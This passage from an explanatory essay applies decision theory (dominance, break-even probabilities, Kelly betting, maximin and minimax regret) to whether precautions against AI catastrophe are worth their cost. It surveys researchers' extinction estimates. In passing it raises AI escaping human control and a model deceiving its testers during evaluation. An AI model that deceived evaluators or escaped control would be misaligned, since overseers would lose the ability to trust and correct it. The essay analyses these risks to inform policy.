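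One way to correct this is to keep the labels but let the probabilities vary with the choice, a method the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s. Schwarz applies it to the student, supposing that she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. He assigns passing a value of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing a value of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. The expected value of studying is then (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, even though not studying is better in each column.

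Jeffrey's own example concerned nuclear weapons. A country is deciding whether to arm, and knows that its rival will copy whatever it does. War is worse if both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is better if neither does:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 | 0 |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the probability of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if they disarm. The expected value is then −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. The table alone cannot show whether deterrence works. Someone who thinks weapons don't affect the probability of war can properly use the dominance argument, and will favour disarming.

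The relabelled matrix would be a correct argument for doing nothing about AI if our precautions could not change whether the catastrophe happens, because they would then be a waste in both columns. People who say that AI development is unstoppable, or that someone else will build it anyway, are claiming something close to this. They may be right about a particular policy, but they have to show that the policy would fail, which is only an assumption in the matrix.

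The other correction is to change the labels to ones the choice cannot affect, such as "the catastrophe would happen if we did nothing." Whether that is true depends on factors like how hard advanced AI is to control and how careful its builders would be if left alone. Acting does not make it false, just as curing an infection does not make it false that the patient would have died without treatment. This label restores the original table, in which doing nothing does not dominate.

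Both methods give the same answer when we apply them properly. If there is a 10% probability that doing nothing would lead to catastrophe, Jeffrey's method assigns catastrophe a probability of 10% if we do nothing and zero if we act. The expected values are then −100 for doing nothing and −10 for acting, the same as in the original table.

The corrected label leaves out what would happen if we did act. A complete list of states would specify, for each choice, whether it leads to catastrophe. Two choices give four possible states, including one in which catastrophe happens either way and one in which it happens only if we act. The two-column table is complete only if neither of these is possible, which is a substantial assumption about AI policy.

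Philosophers disagree about what it means for states to be independent of choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses. Two things are *logically* independent if every combination of them is possible. This requirement is too weak, since even the student could pass or fail whether or not she studies. Two things are *causally* independent if neither influences the other, and *probabilistically* independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Things can be causally independent without being probabilistically independent. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. If that had been true, choosing to smoke would have been evidence of a higher risk of cancer without causing cancer. A theorist who requires only causal independence would let a person who enjoys smoking reason that smoking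 is better with or without the gene, but one who requires probabilistic independence would not.

The dispute could matter for AI if governments restrict it only after seeing frightening evidence, because a restriction would then be a sign that the danger was real, though not a cause of it. Avoiding the restriction for that reason would be odd, like avoiding doctors because people who see them tend to be ill. A government that has already seen the evidence also learns little about the danger from its own decision. So in most practical cases, a label that is independent in one sense will be close enough to independent in the other.

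### Superdominance

A stronger relation, *superdominance*, does not require the states to be independent of the choice. One choice superdominates another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best, and it is strictly better in at least one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a magician who tosses a coin you know nothing about. Betting on heads pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Betting on tails pays nothing if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Betting on heads looks better even if the magician can see your bet and control the coin, because it pays at least $1 and betting on tails pays at most $1.

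Pascal's first argument has this form if we accept his claim that the loser loses nothing. If God does not exist, both choices leave us where we were, and if God exists, wagering for God is far better. But a strict atheist gives zero probability to God's existence, the only case in which the choices differ. For that person the choices are equally good, so the table alone cannot require the wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek went on to consider several stronger kinds of superdominance and argued that none is strong enough to make the choice rationally required.

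His objection has little practical force against someone who is merely doubtful. If acting and not acting were equally good when there was no danger, any probability of danger above zero would be a reason to act. But the objection shows that even the most favourable table with a tie in one column supports acting only if that probability is above zero. An argument that works for people who are certain there is no danger has to show that acting leaves them better off even if they are right.

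### Side benefits

Pascal made such an argument at the end of his notes. He told his reader that wagering for God would bring gains in this life, because the believer becomes honest, humble, generous and a good friend, and gives up only "poisonous pleasures". If so, the worst result of wagering for God is better than the best result of wagering against, and the argument doesn't require the reader to think that God's existence is even possible.

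The running example changes in the same way if acting still costs 10 units but also brings some other good:

| Other good from acting | Value of acting in both columns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | −5 | Acting does not dominate |
| 10 units | 0 | Acting superdominates, with a tie if the danger is not real |
| 12 units | 2 | Acting is better whatever happens |

In the last row, the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. Economists and climate policy writers call such measures "no-regret" measures, because we would be glad to have taken them even if we learned there was no danger.

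The best-known statement of the idea is a cartoon that Joel Pett drew for *USA Today* just before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. A speaker at a climate summit lists the benefits of action, including energy independence, clean air and water, livable cities and healthy children. A man in the audience asks what happens if "it's a big hoax and we create a better world for nothing". Pett wrote in March 2012 that people had asked to reuse the cartoon every week for the previous 27 months. EarthDesk, a blog at Pace University, reports that someone painted it as a mural on a garage in Canada.

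The joke replaces the depression in Craven's grid with a better world, which works if you accept the listed benefits. But the speaker doesn't say what they would cost. Someone who thinks that clean air will cost more than it is worth, or that renewable energy will make electricity unreliable, will still count that box as a loss. Tidman's version of Pascal's wager has the same problem, since people who doubt the danger often also doubt that the measures are worth having anyway.

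If acting is better in every case, the choice between acting and doing nothing does not depend on the danger. A measure with 12 units of benefits and 10 of drawbacks would be worth taking even if nobody had considered the catastrophe. People who disagree about the danger can therefore support the same policy, which is useful in politics, but their agreement is not evidence of how much further they should go.

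A more serious problem arises when a policy has several parts. Suppose it has two. One costs 4 units, brings all 12 units of side benefit and does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The other costs 6 units, prevents the catastrophe and has no side benefit.

| | Danger is not real | Danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Both parts** | 2 | 2 |
| **Only the part with side benefits** | 8 | −992 |
| **Neither part** | 0 | −1,000 |

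Doing both beats doing neither in every column, so an advocate can truthfully say that the package is a net benefit. But a sceptic can ask for only the part that helps even without the danger, which scores 6 higher than doing both if the danger is not real. The choice between the first two rows therefore depends again on how probable the danger is. Doctorow's offer to build open, auditable technology first and fight superhuman AI later may belong in the middle row.

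The AI measures most likely to justify their cost address ordinary problems as well as catastrophic ones. Good security is a plausible example. Protecting models and computers from theft guards a company against rivals, criminals and foreign spies, who are a threat even if AI never escapes human control. Incident reporting, in which companies disclose serious failures, could help others avoid the same fault, whether it led to fraud, bad medical advice or something much worse. Testing also finds defects that customers would complain about.

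These measures do not pay for themselves at every level. Basic security is probably worth having for commercial reasons alone, but keeping out a determined foreign government could cost far more and slow down everyone's work. Ordinary testing catches ordinary mistakes, but testing whether a model is deceiving its testers may bring a company little extra income, and the main reason to pay for it is the possibility that the danger is real. Beyond some point, only the danger can justify further precautions, even though the programme as a whole may still be profitable.

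The gains and losses may also go to different people. A company that reports an embarrassing failure may face lawsuits and lose customers, while the public and its competitors learn from the report. Reporting can then be better for society in every column of the matrix even though it is worse for the company in each one. That would explain why companies might not take a measure that is beneficial overall unless a law requires it.

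It is much harder to show that a long halt in AI development is better in every case. A halt would have some side benefits, such as giving workers and schools more time to adapt. But it would also delay new medicines and other benefits of advanced AI, and over many years that loss could be very large. For a halt to be better even if the danger is not real, its side benefits would have to outweigh that loss.

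Some people would say that acting is better in every case. Someone who expects even obedient AI to put millions of people out of work and concentrate power in a few companies may see a halt as a gain whether or not AI could escape control. On those values, halting dominates, so the probability of extinction does not affect the choice. Bengio and Häggström do not argue this way, since both accept that AI could do a great deal of good.

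## How probable a catastrophe must be to justify acting

If a precaution would be wasted in a false alarm, whether to take it depends on how likely the danger is. The *break-even probability* is the probability of real danger above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting. It depends on the cost of acting (*C*), the loss if the catastrophe happens (*L*), and the effectiveness of acting (*r*). Effectiveness is the probability that acting prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, so if *r* is 0.2, acting prevents it one time in five.

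Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If we do not act, our expected loss is *pL*. If we act, we pay *C* for certain and still face whatever danger remains, so our expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Acting therefore saves *prL* on average and costs *C*, which makes it the better choice when *prL* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the condition

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

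and the right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the running example it is 10/1,000, or 1%, if acting always works. If *r* is only 0.2, it rises to 10/200, or 5%. If *r* is 0.01, it reaches 100%, and a precaution any weaker than that is not worth 10 units even when the danger is certain.

| Version of the example | *C* | *L* | *r* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting always works | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |
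| Acting removes a fifth of the danger | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Acting costs ten times as much | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| The catastrophe is ten times worse | 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Acting costs ten times as much and removes half the danger | 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20% |

The break-even probability rises tenfold if the precaution becomes ten times more expensive or ten times less effective, or if the catastrophe becomes ten times less bad. But some of these terms can vary much more than others. Effectiveness cannot exceed 1, so a better precaution can never bring the break-even probability below *C*/*L*, while a poor one can raise it without limit. Cost ranges from the salaries of a few researchers to the income of a whole industry, depending on the policy. The last row of the table might describe a halt in AI development, though its numbers are invented.

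The loss can vary the most, because it depends on whose lives we count. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, 1.25 million times the present population. If we multiply *L* alone by 1.25 million, the break-even probability in the running example falls from 1% to eight in a billion, and almost any precaution would be justified. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but now thinks it is an impractical detour, since the AI he worries about would kill everyone alive today.

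*C* and *L* may also fall in different years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares continuing all scientific research with pausing it for one year. The pause gives up a year of science but removes that year's risk of an event that ends civilisation. The loss from such an event is everything people would have enjoyed afterwards, discounted so that distant years count for less. If life stays as good as it is now, the whole future is worth 50 present years when each year counts for 2% less than the one before, and 1,000 when each counts for 0.1% less. If *C* falls entirely today, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.1% therefore divides the break-even probability by 20.

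### The Faust parameter

Some people say how much risk they would accept without using a formula. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

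Aaronson's main reason for accepting some risk of extinction was curiosity. He imagined an AI that could tell us the true theory of quantum gravity, or what came before the Big Bang. He was also wary of confident opposition to new technology. He wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but helped to cause the climate crisis by making the world dependent on fossil fuels. Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. In Häggström's account, the reason is instead that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces.

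The Faust parameter is a break-even probability for the choice between building AI and giving it up, assuming that giving it up removes the whole risk. *C* is then the value of the benefits we would give up. Someone whose parameter is 2% values those benefits at 2% of everything the catastrophe would destroy.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% tolerance for an estimate of the actual risk. One commenter accepted the tolerance but told Aaronson that he could not reasonably put the actual risk below 30%, and so ought to oppose the technology. Aaronson then gave an estimate in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He put a probability of about 2% on the race to build generative AI playing a central part in human extinction, and about the same or higher on it playing a central part in saving humanity.

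If both estimates are right, Aaronson doesn't need a Faustian bargain, because giving up AI would not improve humanity's chances of survival. This is the case Leben added to the matrix, now with a probability. If AI has a probability *p* of destroying us and a probability *s* of saving us from something else, acting is justified only if the difference, *p* − *s*, exceeds *C*/*L*. For Aaronson that difference is zero or less, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

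In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson later explained, with some irony, that he had arrived at 2% by taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the roughly 50% that his friends in the AI safety community might consider sane and the roughly 0.1% that his other friends might. The ordinary average is 25%. If he thought each group equally likely to be right, he would need the ordinary average to calculate expected value, because he would have an even chance of facing a 50% risk. An estimate of 2% exceeds the 1% threshold in the running example but not the 5% one, while 25% exceeds both.

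### Häggström's two cautions

Häggström first cautions that even a small probability of catastrophe can mean many expected deaths. If a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. By the same calculation, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths.

Häggström does not think this settles the matter. The 8,000 expected deaths have to be weighed against any lives the product would save, and decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. We all ignore some such risks. Crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start World War I, and Häggström guesses that the chance is above 10⁻³⁰. He would not object to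 an AI model with a risk that small. The highest risk he would accept is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the risk he thinks we face now, but he declines to give a number.

His second caution is that the risk can be repeated. If the head of OpenAI may release one model with a 2% risk of extinction, the same reasoning would permit every later model with the same risk, and every rival's models too. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving two releases is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ.

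| Releases at 2% each | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction is more likely than survival after 35 releases. Someone who wants to keep the total risk across those releases to 2% can allow each only about 0.06%. A Faust parameter therefore has to cover a whole programme of development rather than each product.

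The calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that advanced AI is impossible to control, in which case the first powerful model kills us, and otherwise every model is safe. The total risk is then 2% however many models companies release. The truth probably lies between these two cases, since models built in similar ways share many of their faults. Assuming independence therefore tends to exaggerate how fast the risk builds up. But assuming that every release is equally risky may understate it, because later models are more capable than earlier ones, and surviving a weak model is little evidence that we would survive a strong one.

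*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) draws a more sweeping conclusion from the same mathematics. If we keep taking a small risk of ruin, even one in 10,000, the probability of eventual ruin approaches 1, so the paper recommends treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That goes too far, because at one in 10,000 it takes about 6,900 exposures before ruin is more likely than not, and the probability never approaches 1 if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never rises much above 2%. For AI, the theorem therefore matters less than whether developers can make systems safer faster than they make them more powerful.

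### The Kelly criterion

A related argument uses the Kelly criterion, a 1956 gambling rule for deciding how much of your money to stake on a favourable bet that you can repeat. Suppose a bet doubles your stake 57% of the time and otherwise loses it. Staking everything increases your expected wealth by 14% each round, so a gambler who cares only about expected wealth will stake everything every time. As *On Kelly Betting* (2017) explains, such a gambler is almost certain to go broke if the game goes on long enough. If they start with $1,000, their expected wealth after ten rounds is about $3,700, but that figure comes entirely from a 1 in 276 chance of having just over a million dollars, and otherwise they have nothing.

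The Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. For an even-money bet, this means staking twice the amount by which the chance of winning exceeds one half, which is 14% of your money in this example. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, notes that a gambler who follows the rule without borrowing cannot go bankrupt, because the rule stakes everything only when there is no chance of losing.

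Applied to technology, the argument is that most inventions are good bets and the world should take many of them, but that building a technology that could kill everyone means betting everything we have, which a Kelly gambler would refuse to do however good the odds.

This argument assumes, among other things, that value grows as the logarithm of wealth. Ziemba agreed with the economist Paul Samuelson that the Kelly criterion maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic, and that even for them it guarantees nothing over a finite number of bets. In one simulation of 700 favourable bets, repeated a thousand times, the unluckiest Kelly gambler turned $1,000 into $18. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under this assumption any chance of losing everything outweighs every possible gain. The rule therefore cannot choose between two rows that both include a chance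 of extinction, which is the same problem that Pascal's infinite stake caused for Leben.

The argument also assumes that we face a single bet and can decline it. Developers might reply that they are making a series of small bets, building slightly more powerful systems and watching what happens, but that works only if the danger becomes visible while it is still small. And a country that declines the bet by no longer building AI may still be exposed to the AI that others build.

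In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin says that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues believed in playing an endless series of double-or-nothing bets. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* explains that each extra round raises the player's expected utility, but a player who keeps playing forever is certain to lose everything.

That result depends on prizes that keep doubling, so we can avoid it without adopting the Kelly criterion. Suppose the world is worth 1,000 units, and each AI release adds 30 units but carries an independent 2% risk of destroying everything. The first release is worth the risk, since 0.98 × 1,030 is about 1,009. But the same 2% risk puts more at stake as the world becomes more valuable, and after 16 successful releases another is no longer worth it. Maximizing expected value therefore does lead us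 to stop, but rather late. The chance of getting through all 16 releases is only 72%, so we would have accepted a 28% risk of extinction to raise the expected value of the world by about 7%. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must either give survival more weight than expected value does, or think that 1,000 units is far too low a value for everything we could lose.

### Current estimates

Most of the probabilities of an AI catastrophe that AI researchers and executives stated publicly in 2025 and 2026 are well above 5%. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay in *Time*, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving used to be chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He thinks what we do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.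 He does not claim that his number is precise. It reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them in time. He wants a pause in AI development now.

In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the ten-year risk at one in three at a summit in October, as EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) quoted well-known older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, and Amodei gives a 25% chance that the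 future goes "really, really badly".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has the highest estimate in the range, 99.99%, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Survey estimates are lower than those of most of these individuals. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) reports that AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI will have an extremely bad long-run effect is 5%, the same median Bengio cited.

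The last column of this table shows which of three break-even probabilities from the earlier examples each estimate exceeds. The break-even probability is 1% for a cheap precaution that always works, 5% for a cheap one that removes a fifth of the danger, and 20% for an expensive one that removes half.

| Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | Not stated | 99.99% | 1%, 5% and 20% |
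| Irving | Everyone dies | Not stated, but decided within 2 to 10 years | About 50% | 1%, 5% and 20% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 33% | 1%, 5% and 20% |
| Amodei | The future goes very badly | Not stated | 25% | 1%, 5% and 20% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 1% and 5% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | 1% and 5%, possibly 20% |
| Median surveyed researcher | Extremely bad long-run effect | Long run | 5% | 1% |
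| Aaronson (2023) | AI race is central to human extinction | Not stated | About 2% | 1% |

Others decline to give a number. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, said publicly in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune only that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. We can't use any of these statements to determine whether a precaution with a finite cost is worth taking.

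Mandel (2023) examined professional forecasts and public opinion data and found that people saw a greater risk of world catastrophe or extinction from artificial general intelligence than from other existential dangers.

When any of these estimates is used in the formula, *L* has to be the loss from the outcome that the estimate describes. Amodei's 25% includes futures that go very badly without killing everyone, so the average loss may be smaller than the loss from extinction, which would make the break-even probability higher.

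The probability must also cover only the period the action protects. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the payoff by 10 units and removes only that year's risk. If the risk is constant, Hinton's upper figure of 20% over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, below the 1% threshold. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is just over 1% a year, and Turner's one in three is about 4%. An estimate that easily justifies a permanent solution may not justify a temporary one that lowers the payoff as much, unless researchers can use the time to make later years safer.

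The *p* in the formula is the probability of catastrophe *if we do nothing more*, but most people who give an estimate are predicting what will actually happen. Turner said the outcome "depends on what we do next". If someone estimates 10% because they expect governments to halve the risk, their *p* is 20%, and that is the relevant figure for judging whether governments should act.

Finally, these people are not a representative sample. Newspapers are more likely to report a striking number than a dull one. Many of the researchers also know each other and have read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Some dispute whether estimates like these are good enough to guide policy at all.

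### Building an estimate from scenarios

Most of these numbers are personal judgments, and outsiders can't check how anyone reached them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a more open procedure. They think the main obstacle is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI, and that people tend to assume the worst disaster on record is the worst possible.

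Carpenter and colleagues model their proposal on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the time of day, the size of the explosion and the direction of the wind. Under the proposal, an agency would write a detailed story in which AI contributes to a catastrophe, for example by helping a terrorist make a nerve agent. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and write another story.

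The expected loss per year from each scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. A disaster with a probability of one in 1,000 per year and damage of $50 billion adds $50 million a year to the total. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much expected loss an analyst would miss by not doing the exercise. An analyst with only a 40% chance of thinking of this disaster unprompted would underestimate the annual loss by $30 million on average.

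Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters should help, because someone who spends weeks imagining a disaster may come to find it too plausible. Carpenter and colleagues worry about exaggerated estimates of disasters bad enough to make a regulator ban a technology, and hope that detailed stories will make implausible ones easier to spot. They also admit that underwriters get no feedback when the disaster never happens. They model the resulting errors as random, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. But underwriters who share a mistaken view of AI would all err in the same direction, and repeating the exercise would not correct the error.

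The method works better for survivable disasters than for extinction. Its model treats catastrophes as events that can recur, each with its own losses, but extinction can happen only once. A detailed scenario is also much less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. Even if the underwriters priced 50 routes to extinction perfectly, the total would omit every route that nobody had thought of, and an AI more intelligent than the people who wrote the scenarios might well find one of those.

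## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

The break-even formula needs a probability, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has one for AI catastrophe that a government could rely on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster trying to persuade a sceptic can appeal only to personal judgment. A car insurer can point to the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, but there is no such theory of how technology will advance and how governments will respond.

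To show how far judgments differ, Narayanan and Kapoor use a forecasting tournament from late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances of extinction by AI before 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

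Few of the experts and superforecasters changed their minds. In the running example, a precaution that always works is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, so the median expert would take it and the median superforecaster would not.

Track records cannot settle which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. By one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold for a whole career without anyone noticing. This argument is weaker against the highest estimates, because by the same formula a habit of never going below 10% would show up after about ten thousand forecasts, though only if the forecaster had the habit on every subject and not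 just on AI.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using such numbers in policy, partly because they let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress but doubt that skill at making them carries over to predicting extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that it does. The lack of data does not favour low estimates either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people worry about.

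Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. Price instead placed the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger. The two positions are compatible if Price is asking only for attention and research, which restrict nobody.

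### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Doubting the estimates does not make the danger small. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction by AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine" the *safe uncertainty fallacy*.

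Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and did not find one. One candidate was that we can trust new inventions because none of the hundred or so major ones since farming began has killed everyone. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has also replaced an earlier human one about a dozen times, wiping it out each time, so anyone relying on one comparison must argue for it over the other. He also rejects giving extinction a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred possible futures. If an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, but adding to this list would not make us any safer. Lack of proof doesn't justify assuming there is no chance at all, either. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when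 nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar fault. He would give 50% to any statement we know nothing about, and ask for an argument before accepting any other figure. But the probability then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The danger gets one half if the states are "real" and "not real", and two thirds if we split "real" into "real and preventable" and "real and unpreventable" and give all three states equal probability. Alexander did not rely on the rule for AI, where his estimate was 33%.

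Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in its plain form. They largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't want governments to do nothing. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the subject is so uncertain. They could answer that we sometimes know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. That is true, but people who favour restrictions can make the same argument.

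### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend *resilience*, which means preparing now so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. Their comparison fits in a matrix:

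| | AI is a normal technology | AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers** | Helps | Helps |
| **More competition and freely downloadable models** | Helps | Could make it harder to control |
| **Nonproliferation** | Concentrates power in a few companies | Might help to contain it |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on all sides will accept the "no-regret" measures in the top row, and most people probably could. But the top row does not dominate the bottom one, since nonproliferation might do more good if superintelligence is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously pursuing the middle row for now, which is a bet that the left column is true. So they still need a rough judgment about which column is more likely, even though they distrust precise figures.

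*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies that nonproliferation would not work, an argument that does not depend on the matrix's columns. Downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can buy a few months at most. The paper recommends that governments use that time to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. This work helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. The paper admits that governments have neglected it, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a few companies can take a single order from the executive.

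This is a good case for resilience against people who misuse AI. It is less convincing against a loss of human control, because society cannot learn from a permanent catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail smaller tests before anyone trusts them with important decisions, which would give us a chance to learn in time. They may be wrong if a clever model could deceive its testers, as Häggström worries.

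### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have rules that need no probabilities at all. *Maximin* picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* uses the gap between what we got and the best we could have got in the same state, and picks the choice whose largest gap is smallest. In the original running example both rules favour acting, but that example assumes that acting always works. If it might fail, the danger column splits in two:

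| | Danger is not real | Danger is real and acting works | Danger is real and acting fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | −10 | −10 | −1,010 |
| **Do not act** | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst result of acting is now −1,010, while the worst result of not acting is −1,000, so doing nothing is the better choice under maximin. This would be true even if the precaution lowered the payoff by just one unit and failed once in a million times, because maximin compares only the worst result in each row.

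To apply minimax regret, we subtract each value from the best value in its column:

| | Danger is not real | Danger is real and acting works | Danger is real and acting fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Do not act** | 0 | 990 | 0 | 990 |

Acting can cost us at most 10 units compared with the alternative, while not acting can cost us 990, so minimax regret favours acting.

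Planning for the worst is therefore not enough by itself to justify precaution. The comparison of worst outcomes in Craven's video supports acting only if acting is certain to prevent the worst outcome, and nobody can promise that for AI.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same conflict in an example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die regardless, and the iron would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the iron is added and the lake still dies. Minimax regret favours adding the iron, because the largest regret is then 5, compared with 7 for leaving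 the lake alone. Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he accepts maximin's answer. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret, since it gives some weight to the benefits we forgo and can favour a precaution that may not work.

Minimax regret seems closer to common sense in both examples, but it has a strange consequence. If acting costs *C* and the catastrophe causes a loss of *L*, the largest regret is *C* from acting and *L* − *C* from not acting, so the rule favours acting whenever *C* is less than half of *L*. In the running example, this means paying up to 500 units for the precaution, however unlikely the danger is and however rarely the precaution works. Someone maximising expected value would pay that much only on the rather extreme assumptions that the danger has a 50% chance of being real and the precaution never fails.

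Adding one more disaster to the matrix, however unlikely, can also reverse what minimax regret recommends. Suppose we add Leben's possibility that humanity will need advanced AI to survive some other threat. In that column, acting (giving up AI) leads to extinction, while not acting loses nothing. The largest regret from acting is now 1,010, which is more than the 990 from not acting, so minimax regret switches to doing nothing.

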